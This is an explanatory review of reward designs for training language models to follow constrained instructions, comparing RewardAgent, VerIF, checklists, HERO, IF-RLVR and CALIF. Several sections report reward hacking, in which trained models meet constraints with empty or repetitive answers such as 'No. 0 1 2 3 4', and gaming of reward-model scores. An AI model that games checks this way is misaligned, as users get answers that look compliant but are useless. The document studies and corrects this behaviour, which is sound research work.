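For the constraint check, a model lists the hard constraints stated in the request, here the word limit and the comma ban. For each constraint, it writes a Python function that takes an answer and returns true or false. RewardAgent runs the functions, and if one crashes, the model gets the error message and rewrites the code. The check's score is the share of constraints the answer meets, so the plain summary about the bridge gets 1 and the elegant one gets 0. Rewriting code that crashes doesn't fix a function that runs but tests the wrong thing, for instance by counting characters instead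 of words.

The fact check looks for a claim on which two answers disagree, gathers evidence from a search engine or from the model's own knowledge, and scores each answer's accuracy. The final reward is a weighted sum:

R = λ·r + w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂

Here r is the reward model's score, a₁ and a₂ are the results of the two checks, and λ, w₁ and w₂ are weights. A check that the router didn't pick drops out of the sum. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

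### Results on the constraint pairs

The main version of RewardAgent uses ArmoRM as its reward model and GPT-4o mini for everything else. The table gives the percentage of the 444 pairs in which each grader chose the compliant answer. The first two percentages combine results that Peng and colleagues report separately by number of broken constraints.

| Grader | Compliant answer chosen |
|---|---|
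| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 56.1 |
| ArmoRM | 62.8 |
| RewardAgent, with a GPT-4o mini score in place of the constraint check | 60.4 |
| RewardAgent | 75.5 |
| RewardAgent, always using only the constraint check | 77.5 |

Replacing the code with a direct rating from GPT-4o mini lowered the system's score by 15 points, making it no better than ArmoRM alone. GPT-4o mini judged these answers poorly, but it could write programs to check them fairly well. A version of RewardAgent in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the code scored only 66.9%, so the gain depends on how well the model writes the tests.

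Accuracy improved most over ArmoRM when the rejected answer broke one constraint, rising from 59.5% to 78.0%. When it broke two, accuracy rose only from 66.2% to 69.2%. If the checks worked equally well on all pairs, two violations should be easier to catch than one. The code checks only hard constraints, so the difference may come from a different mix of hard and soft constraints in the two groups.

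Later tests on the same pairs suggest that the code checks often end in a tie. In *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues tested generated code without a reward model. It chose correctly in 60.6% of the pairs in which the rejected answer broke only hard constraints, and in 13.2% of those in which it broke only soft ones. Because random guessing would get about 50%, the 13.2% makes sense only if ties count as wrong. The code presumably gave both answers the same score in most of the soft pairs and in many of the hard ones. When the checks tie in RewardAgent, ArmoRM makes the decision, and polish can then decide the outcome without having to outweigh a difference in the check scores.

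### When a preference score outweighs a violation

Suppose the checks do work. A request has n hard constraints, answer A meets all of them, and answer B breaks k. Leaving out the fact check, their rewards are

R(A) = λ·r(A) + w

R(B) = λ·r(B) + w·(1 − k/n)

Subtracting one from the other shows that B wins exactly when

λ·[r(B) − r(A)] > w·k/n

The weighted gap in preference score must exceed the weight of the checks times the share of constraints broken.

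A user might ask for a notice of at most 50 words that has a title in capitals, includes the word "detour" and uses no commas. A plain notice meets all four constraints, so its check score is 1. An elegant one meets three but has 60 words, so its check score is 0.75. With RewardAgent's weights, the elegant notice wins only if the reward model scores it more than 0.25 higher. If ArmoRM gives the plain notice 0.10 and the elegant one 0.18, the totals are 1.10 and 0.93, and the plain notice wins.

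Whether a lead of 0.25 is likely depends on the reward model's scale. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and instruction following, and uses a small network to weight them according to the prompt. To counter a preference for long answers, ArmoRM also subtracts a multiple of its verbosity rating from each of the others. Wang and colleagues' model card for ArmoRM gives the final score's range as 0 to 1, so a lead of 0.25 is possible, but it would take up a quarter of the range.

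Typical gaps are much smaller. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured the gap between the better and worse answers in about 695 RewardBench pairs. The average for ArmoRM was between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the type of pair. These figures are approximate, because Nadaf weighted the 19 ratings equally instead of using the weights ArmoRM sets for each prompt. They also come from ordinary pairs, so they don't show how far ArmoRM would favour a polished answer that breaks a constraint over a plain one that complies. But breaking one of four constraints lowers the reward by at least twice the largest average gap, so RewardAgent's code probably decides most comparisons in which it finds a difference.

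That result depends heavily on the choice of ArmoRM. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, Nadaf found average score gaps of 4.5 to 9.4. Breaking every constraint lowers the score in RewardAgent's formula by at most 1, so with Skywork's raw scores the checks would hardly ever change which response wins. If Skywork scored the elegant notice 6.4 higher, its average gap on helpfulness pairs, the checks would need a weight above 25.6 for the plain notice to win. Peng and colleagues note that RewardAgent can use any reward model, but a developer who swapped in another would have to rescale the scores or change the weights.

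Even with ArmoRM, the penalty for breaking one constraint shrinks as the list grows. In a request with 20 hard constraints, breaking one lowers the score by only 0.05, which is well within the usual gaps between ArmoRM's scores. The fact check also has the same weight as the whole constraint check, so an answer that breaks one constraint in four can make up the loss by scoring better on facts.

Giving the checks more weight makes all of this less likely, but it also makes errors in their code more harmful, because a faulty test lowers the reward for a compliant answer by just as much. Pyatkin and colleagues limit the preference score differently, by comparing it with a threshold, so that a score far above the threshold earns no more than one just above it.

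### Selecting and training with RewardAgent

Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent for best-of-n selection. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 32 answers per prompt, and RewardAgent's picks did better than ArmoRM's on IFEval and on CELLO, another test of complex instructions. Bypassing the router and running the constraint check on all of these prompts improved the picks further.

They had ArmoRM and the weaker version of RewardAgent score the same two sets of answers. One set came from UltraFeedback, a public collection with four models' answers to each prompt, and the other had eight answers per prompt from Zephyr itself. They labelled the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on these pairs. MT-Bench is a general chat test in which an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10.

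| Answers | Grader | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Zephyr's own | ArmoRM | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr's own | RewardAgent | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices alone raised the IFEval score by 9 to 15 points, so a preference reward doesn't necessarily teach a model to ignore constraints. RewardAgent made no clear difference on the UltraFeedback answers, but on Zephyr's own answers it added 5.5 points on IFEval and 7.6 on CELLO. This may be because UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different quality, so both graders often choose the same best answer. Eight answers from one model are more alike, so the checks may affect the choice more often. RewardAgent also checked facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate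 the effect of the constraint check.

### VerIF replaces the preference score with a judge's verdict

The *VerIF* reward is the average of two scores. Code gives an answer 1 if it meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, does the same for the soft constraints. The reward can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it includes no general preference score.

An answer that breaks a hard constraint scores at most 0.5, and one that meets them all scores at least 0.5. If the code is right, a violating answer can therefore never beat a compliant one, but it can tie if it satisfies the soft constraints and the compliant answer doesn't. If a user asks for a graceful summary of at most 50 words, a graceful summary of 71 words and a clumsy one of 35 both score 0.5. Multiplying the verdicts, which Peng and colleagues mention but didn't use in training, would give both answers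 0. Another drawback of averaging is that breaking one hard constraint lowers the score as much as breaking all of them, so meeting the rest doesn't raise the score of an answer that has missed one.

Peng and colleagues used this reward and several variants to train Tulu 3 SFT, a model that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. The table gives percentages.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
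|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

The full reward raised the IFEval score by 16 points. For comparison, the finished Tulu 3 scored 79.7%. It started from the same model and went through DPO on about 271,000 pairs, then further training with code checks.

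When QwQ judged the hard constraints as well as the soft ones, the IFEval score fell by 2.8 points, within the margin of error of about 4.5. This comparison is close to the direct test that Zeng and colleagues didn't run, in which only the grader changes. A larger drop would not have been surprising, because QwQ missed more than half of the hard violations in Zeng and colleagues' test when it judged all the constraints at once. Perhaps its mistakes were too irregular for the model being trained to exploit, or the run was too short. The choice of judge for the soft constraints mattered more. With Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the score fell by 7.6 points even though code still checked the hard constraints.

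Leaving out a preference score didn't make the answers worse in general. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to ordinary requests, Tulu's score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. The score of a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

Using QwQ as the judge takes a lot of compute, though. It ran on eight graphics processors, and computing the rewards took about 80% of each training step's time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ's verdicts needed only one processor, and the model trained with it reached 80.0% on IFEval.

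### Checklist feedback averages the judge and the program

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) combines an AI judge with code checks at the level of individual requirements. For every prompt, a model writes a checklist and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-72B then scores an answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 of these scores. If a program can check the item exactly, the program also gives a score of 0 or 100, and the item's final score is the mean of the two. The answer's total score is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance.

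Polish can outweigh a violation under this rule, especially when the judge is lenient. Suppose a checklist has five equally important items, one of them a word limit, and the judge gives every answer 95 for the limit, even those that exceed it. A compliant answer scores 97.5 on that item and an overlong one 47.5. This difference lowers the overlong answer's total by 10 points, so it still wins if it leads by an average of more than 12.5 points on the other four items. If the judge gave the overlong answer 5 for the limit instead, that lead would have to exceed 23.75 points.

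Averaging the program's score with the judge's protects against bad programs. In one published example, the user wants a greeting translated into Spanish, and one answer is a garble of several languages. The program that checks for Spanish passes it, but the judge gives it 0.

The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item. This filter probably keeps many pairs in which one answer breaks a checkable constraint, but it selects only by the size of the difference on an item. If the violating answer has the higher total score, DPO still treats it as the preferred one.

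The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training and after DPO with different graders. "Plain judge" is Qwen2.5-72B scoring whole answers without a checklist. The first three columns show how often a model met all constraints on IFEval (strict score), IFEval (loose score) and FollowBench. AI judges score the last two columns.

| Grader | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
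|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 72.5 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 68.0 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Plain judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training on Skywork's choices raised the AlpacaEval score by 11 points and lowered the strict IFEval score by 4.5. That drop could be chance, but the gap between the strict and loose scores is stronger evidence because both come from the same answers. The loose check ignores formatting marks and the first or last line. Before training, the answers to about 14 of the 541 prompts passed only the loose check, compared with about 42 afterward. The preference reward seems to have led the model to add polish, such as bold text or an opening remark, that broke constraints the answers would otherwise have met.

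Training with checklists avoided the drop but didn't raise the strict score. After this training, responses to about 25 prompts passed only the loose check. Viswanathan and colleagues describe their method as the only one that improved every benchmark, but for IFEval this is true only under the loose score.

It also isn't clear how much the programs contributed. On FollowBench, the model scored 75.3% with both the programs and the judge, 73.8% without the programs, and 73.6% without the judge. When the researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B instead, leaving out the programs raised the score from 51.7% to 55.3%.

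### HERO keeps passing and failing answers apart

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose a rule called HERO that rules out a trade between preference and correctness. The verifier first divides a group of answers to one prompt into those that pass and those that fail. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each set, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If s is an answer's rescaled score, its reward is

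−α + 2α·s if it fails

1 − β + 2β·s if it passes

With α and β both at 0.05, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The ranges can't overlap as long as α and β add up to less than 1, whatever scale the reward model uses. HERO also multiplies the rewards by a factor that is larger for prompts where the reward model's scores vary more. The factor is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't change how those answers rank.

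All of the evidence comes from mathematics, where the verifier compares a final answer with a reference solution. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two where GPT-4o had to decide whether the model's answer matched the reference.

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
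|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Tao and colleagues also tried weighted sums like RewardAgent's. With 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on the verifier, accuracy on the easily checked benchmarks was between 55.9% and 58.7%, no clear improvement on the verifier alone. HERO without its per-prompt factor scored 60.8%, so most of its advantage over the sums probably comes from keeping the two sets apart. They don't say whether they rescaled the reward model's scores before adding them. Without rescaling, a large gap in those scores might have outweighed the verifier even when it had 90% of the weight.

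Training on the reward model alone could raise its scores while making answers less accurate. On problems with hard-to-check answers, the average reward model score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150.

HERO's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its verifier. If a word counter wrongly passes an overlong answer, that answer gets a reward of at least 0.95, and only polish separates its reward from those of compliant answers. The reverse error is common in mathematics. One verifier that Tao and colleagues tested accepted only 38.6% of correct answers to hard-to-check problems, and under HERO a wrongly rejected answer can't get more than 0.05.

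Polish also has more influence than the narrow ranges suggest when every answer to a prompt fails, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when a group has no larger ones. If eight failing answers have evenly spaced rewards from −0.05 to 0.05, the top answer gets an advantage of +1.53, and training makes that answer more likely. Tao and colleagues see this as a strength, because the model learns nothing from such a group with a verifier alone. When they gave graded scores to the failing answers but not to the passing ones, accuracy on easily checked problems rose from 59.4% to 61.4%.

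In mathematics, the best of several wrong solutions may well be nearly right. But with a 50-word limit, the reward model might favour the best-written of eight overlong summaries, even if another was only two words over. Scoring failing answers by how far they miss the limit would avoid this, but HERO doesn't do this, and nobody has tested it on such constraints.

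## Training on code checks alone, and restoring answer quality

When the reward comes only from code checks, polish can't make up for a broken constraint, but the model can also earn the reward without answering the question. Training on such a reward is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), an early account of the method, included examples of models over-optimising their answers to prompts with constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues later measured the loss of answer quality and tried to reduce it by restoring a preference score.

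### What IF-RLVR gains and loses

IF-RLVR, a version of RLVR for instruction following, takes ordinary requests from Tulu 3's training data and adds constraints to each. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types written for training, and a list of conflicts prevents contradictory combinations. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, verifiers score them, and GRPO updates the model using the scores.

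IFBench then tests the model on constraints it hasn't practised. Some of its 58 constraint types came from users of language models, and others cover basic skills such as counting and copying. For example, one requires every sentence to end with an emoji, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. The researchers added the constraints to 300 prompts from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

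The table shows results for Tulu 3 8B, which had already gone through DPO. The last row is for the reward with a preference score.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| IF-RLVR with preference threshold | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

IF-RLVR raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so the model learned to follow more than the constraint types it trained on. The gain was largest for constraints on the choice and order of words, where the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. But the AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points. The mathematics score hardly changed, which suggests the model kept most of its abilities but answered ordinary requests worse.

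One published answer shows how bad the problem can get. The prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to maximise its daily profit, and what the profit would be. It also asks for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The correct solution is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The model's answer only repeats the five required words in bold, which, with enough repetition, satisfies all the length, highlighting and keyword requirements.

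Switching to DPO doesn't look like an easy fix. When Pyatkin and colleagues used verifiers to label pairs for DPO, the model scored 79.7% on IFEval, compared with 89.7% when they trained the same starting model with GRPO on the same prompts. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) found no improvement from DPO on verified answers. DPO needs both a passing and a failing answer to form a pair, and only about a fifth of their instructions produced both.

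### A preference threshold

To make the model answer the question as well, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score, S, to the verifiers' reward, V. The final reward is

V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score.

An answer that breaks a constraint can still win, though, because V is a weighted sum over the constraints. Suppose a prompt has three constraints, each with a weight of 1. An answer above the threshold that meets two of them earns 2 + 1 = 3, while an answer below it that meets all three earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Being above the threshold is worth 1.5 points, which outweighs one broken constraint but not two. If V were 1 for full compliance and 0 otherwise, an answer that broke any constraint would always earn 0, and a fully compliant answer would earn at least 0.5.

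After 1,100 training steps, the AlpacaEval score was 31.6, close to where it started. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as slightly worse at following instructions than the one trained on verifiers alone. That understates the loss on IFBench, where about three-quarters of the gain disappeared. With only 300 prompts, the remaining rise from 25.5 to 30 could be chance. The improvement on IFEval is more convincing, but it covers constraint types that the model had practised. A different threshold might have done better, as might a longer run, since Pyatkin and colleagues typically trained for about 2,000 steps.

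### Mixing constraints with other tasks

*Olmo 3* (2025) takes another approach, training open models on a mixture of constrained prompts, mathematics, programming and general chat. An answer to a constrained prompt earns a reward only if it meets every constraint, while Qwen3-32B scores the chat answers for quality. In the mixture for the reasoning models, about 29% of the prompts have constraints and 20% are chat.

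In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on constraints alone raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score. Training on the mixture produced a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

The results for the finished models are less reassuring. The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning. Unlike "Instruct" models, "Think" models reason before answering. For 32B Think, the middle figure is from step 750 and the last is from step 2,300.

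| Model | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| 32B Think | 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 |
| 7B Instruct | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

AlpacaEval scores fell for three of the four models, and 32B Think's score kept falling as training continued. The scores are corrected for length, so shorter answers alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

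The code checks on constraints may not be the main cause either. About half of the training prompts were mathematics or programming, which could also have changed how the models write. The loss also doesn't closely follow the gain in compliance, since 32B Instruct lost almost ten points on AlpacaEval while gaining only 3.4 on IFBench.

### Full marks for "No. 0 1 2 3 4"

AlpacaEval's requests have no added constraints, so it can't show how well a model answers when it must also meet a constraint. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this by having leading models answer IFBench's requests with and without the constraints. Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the underlying request.

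All the models scored well without constraints. Adding constraints lowered their ratings, and the models that met the most constraints lost the most. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in one answer. It wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which meets the constraint and so gets full marks on IFBench. The judges gave that answer an average of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the explanation the model wrote without the constraint.

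Part of this pattern is unavoidable. A model that uses only words of prime length will probably write worse than one that ignores the constraint. But that doesn't excuse DeepSeek's answer, since a full explanation can easily include five numbers.

Such answers make IFBench scores hard to interpret. In mid-2025, Pyatkin and colleagues reported that leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%. The scores measure only whether answers meet the constraints, so some of the progress could come from answers that are of little use.

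Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model met more of IFBench's constraints but answered the requests less well. A model could therefore keep about the same AlpacaEval score, as 7B Think did, and still give poorer answers when it has a constraint to meet.

### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why this happens. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. Then

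p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the answer given both the request and the constraints. The denominator is the same for every answer, so only the two factors in the numerator affect which answer is most probable. The first is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, which a verifier represents. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which IF-RLVR's reward leaves out. For "No. 0 1 2 3 4", the first factor is as high as possible but the second is very low, because hardly anyone would answer a request for an explanation that way.

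This argument identifies something missing from the reward, but probability isn't the same as quality, because a dull, conventional answer can be more probable than an excellent, unusual one.

To estimate the second factor, the researchers use a frozen copy of the model from before training. They give it the request without the constraints and average the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, this average fell from −1.50 before training, or a probability of about 22% per token, to −5.91 after IF-RLVR, or about 0.3%.

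Rewarding high probability directly taught the model to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after ordinary IF-RLVR.

### A band of acceptable probabilities

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, avoids this by setting a floor and a ceiling. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with its constraints and once without. The researchers compute the average log-probability of both answers given the request alone. The constrained answer's value is the floor, ℓ₀, because the trained model shouldn't do worse than the original one did. The unconstrained answer's value is the ceiling, ℓ₁, because a still higher value may be a sign of repetition. If v is the share of constraints that a new answer meets and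 ℓ is its average log-probability, its reward is

v if ℓ < ℓ₀

v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0

0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

An answer inside the band that meets no constraints also gets 0. If the floor is above the ceiling, there is no bonus, and an answer gets v up to the ceiling and 0 above it.

The bonus of 0.1 is too small to make up for a broken constraint. Training prompts have at most five constraints, so breaking one lowers the reward by at least 0.2. An answer that meets all five but is below the floor gets 1.0, while one that meets four and is inside the band gets 0.9. With ten constraints, an answer inside the band that broke one would tie with an answer below the floor that met them all. Above the ceiling, however, even a fully compliant answer gets 0, less than the 0.2 for an answer below the floor that meets one constraint in five.

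Even so, the bonus can have a large effect when answers would otherwise tie. If all eight answers to a prompt meet every constraint, with four inside the band and four below it, GRPO gives those inside an advantage of +1 and those below −1. With verifiers alone, all eight would get an advantage of zero.

### Results with CALIF

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the Tulu 3 8B model that Pyatkin and colleagues had started from. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The table gives averages over the five setups on IFBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality.

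| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept answer quality at its original level but achieved only about 43% of IF-RLVR's gain in compliance. For Tulu 3 8B, it reached 29.8% on IFBench, close to the 30% that Pyatkin and colleagues got with their preference threshold. Neither result shows that this model can keep most of IF-RLVR's gain without writing worse answers.

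Yoon and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

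Without the floor, improbable answers also got the 0.1-point bonus, and the results were much like those of IF-RLVR. Most of the protection for answer quality therefore comes from withholding the bonus from answers below the floor. Without the ceiling, answers grew longer and their quality fell somewhat.

The floor and ceiling each depend on a single randomly sampled answer, but this seems to matter little. The results hardly changed when the researchers estimated the bounds from eight answers instead, which made the band slightly narrower or wider. Quality also held up at every bonus size they tried between 0.001 and 1, though larger bonuses generally meant smaller gains in compliance.

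A simpler remedy is to strengthen the penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. This restored the quality score to 3.98, but the model then met only 23.00% of constraints, barely more than the 22.22% it met before training.

### Using a judge's score for the bonus

A developer could also give the bonus for a good rating from an AI judge. Yoon and colleagues tried this with two judges: the original version of the model in training and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. An answer got the 0.1 bonus if it met at least one constraint and its rating was above that judge's average.

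| Source of the bonus | Tulu 3 8B: constraints met (%) | Tulu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints met (%) | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Model judges itself | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF met the most constraints in both cases, but it led by at most four points on a benchmark of 300 prompts. Training with the larger judge produced the highest quality ratings, as expected, since that judge used the same instructions in training as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the test. On benchmarks with other grading criteria, CALIF did better than both judges on most measures for Tulu 3 8B, but the results for Qwen3-4B were more mixed.

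CALIF's clearest advantage is that it adds little to training. It needs no second model or written ratings, and at most one extra pass of each answer through the frozen copy that training already uses.

### Is the loss of quality real?

All of these quality scores come from AI judges, whose instructions may favour long answers. The prompt that Yoon and colleagues took from Pyatkin and colleagues instructs the judge to consider depth, including whether the answer covers the topic "thoroughly, with sufficient detail". IF-RLVR cut Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 485 tokens to 152, so the judge may have marked down some answers just for being concise. The judge also rated each answer against the request without its constraints, so it could have penalised odd formatting the user had asked for. Neither group had people rate the answers.

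The published examples show that brevity is only part of the explanation. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The model trained with IF-RLVR listed the four terms after the required marks but defined none of them. Another user asked for an explanation of some code, with no word appearing more than five times. The trained model replied only "config". Before training, it had explained the code in three sentences that also met the constraint.

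The objection is stronger in a third example, about relativistic speed, where the trained model gave a correct one-sentence definition and then stated that every sentence ended with an emoji. GPT-5.6 Sol rated this answer 2 out of 10, although some readers might have found the definition sufficient.

The code example fits a wider pattern. When a model's answer met the constraints both before and after IF-RLVR, its quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points. The model had already met those constraints with a better answer, so meeting them didn't require the loss. With CALIF, the corresponding change was +0.01.

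Guo and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. They wrote trap instructions that invite shortcuts, such as asking for a blog title in double angle brackets, like "<<title>>". A program checks whether the model copied the placeholder or used another known trick. They did not train on these traps. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with code checks alone, it used a known trick on 65.7% of the traps at its worst point.

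Their remedy is to have an AI judge decide whether each answer fulfils the user's intent, and to reward an answer only if it passes that test and all the others. An answer that fails a code check therefore gets no reward, even if the judge passes it. Adding the intent test to a reward that already combined code checks and other AI checks lowered the rate of shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. These rates apply only to instructions designed to elicit shortcuts, so they don't show how common empty answers are in normal use.

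Yoon and colleagues also used AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, three benchmarks that break each request into specific criteria. AI judges do much of the grading here too, but they mostly check particular requirements instead of giving a general rating for depth. Across five setups and nine measures, CALIF beat the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR beat it in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, because several measures summarise the same answers in different ways.

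The most relevant of these measures is ComplexBench's score for whether answers are useful and factually correct. IF-RLVR lowered it in all five setups, by between 0.7 and 10.2 points, while CALIF changed it by less than a point in each. For Tulu 3 8B, IF-RLVR raised the format score from 51.4 to 55.4 but lowered the usefulness score from 58.9 to 50.0. Qwen3-4B with reasoning had the smallest drop in usefulness, and its AdvancedIF score rose from 41.1% to 44.6% after IF-RLVR. So the damage from training on code checks alone varies a good deal between models.
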